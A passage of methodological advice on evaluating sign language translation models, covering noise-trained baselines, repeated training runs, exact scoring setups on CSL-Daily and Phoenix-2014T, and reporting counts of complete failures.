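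6. Run the chosen checkpoint on the test set with the same scores and controls. Also train a version of the model on noise and test it on noise, as Jo and colleagues did with EEG. Its score estimates how well the model can do from the texts alone.

7. Repeat the training several times and publish the average and spread, along with the number of checkpoints and configurations considered. Give the exact scoring program and text processing. In *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation*, the same CSL-Daily baseline scored 10.41 with one program and 11.66 with another. The paper also warns that many researchers add a full stop to every Phoenix-2014T sentence, which raises BLEU without any improvement in translation.

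Evaluations should report the number of complete failures alongside average scores. In Ranum and colleagues' results, systems answered no question correctly for 7 to 10% of sentences on Phoenix-2014T and 28 to 67% on CSL-Daily. Such failures are much rarer in established translation and speech recognition systems, so the ordinary test set may contain too few for a useful count. Those systems also need tests with unfamiliar subjects, silence or other inputs known to cause unrelated output.
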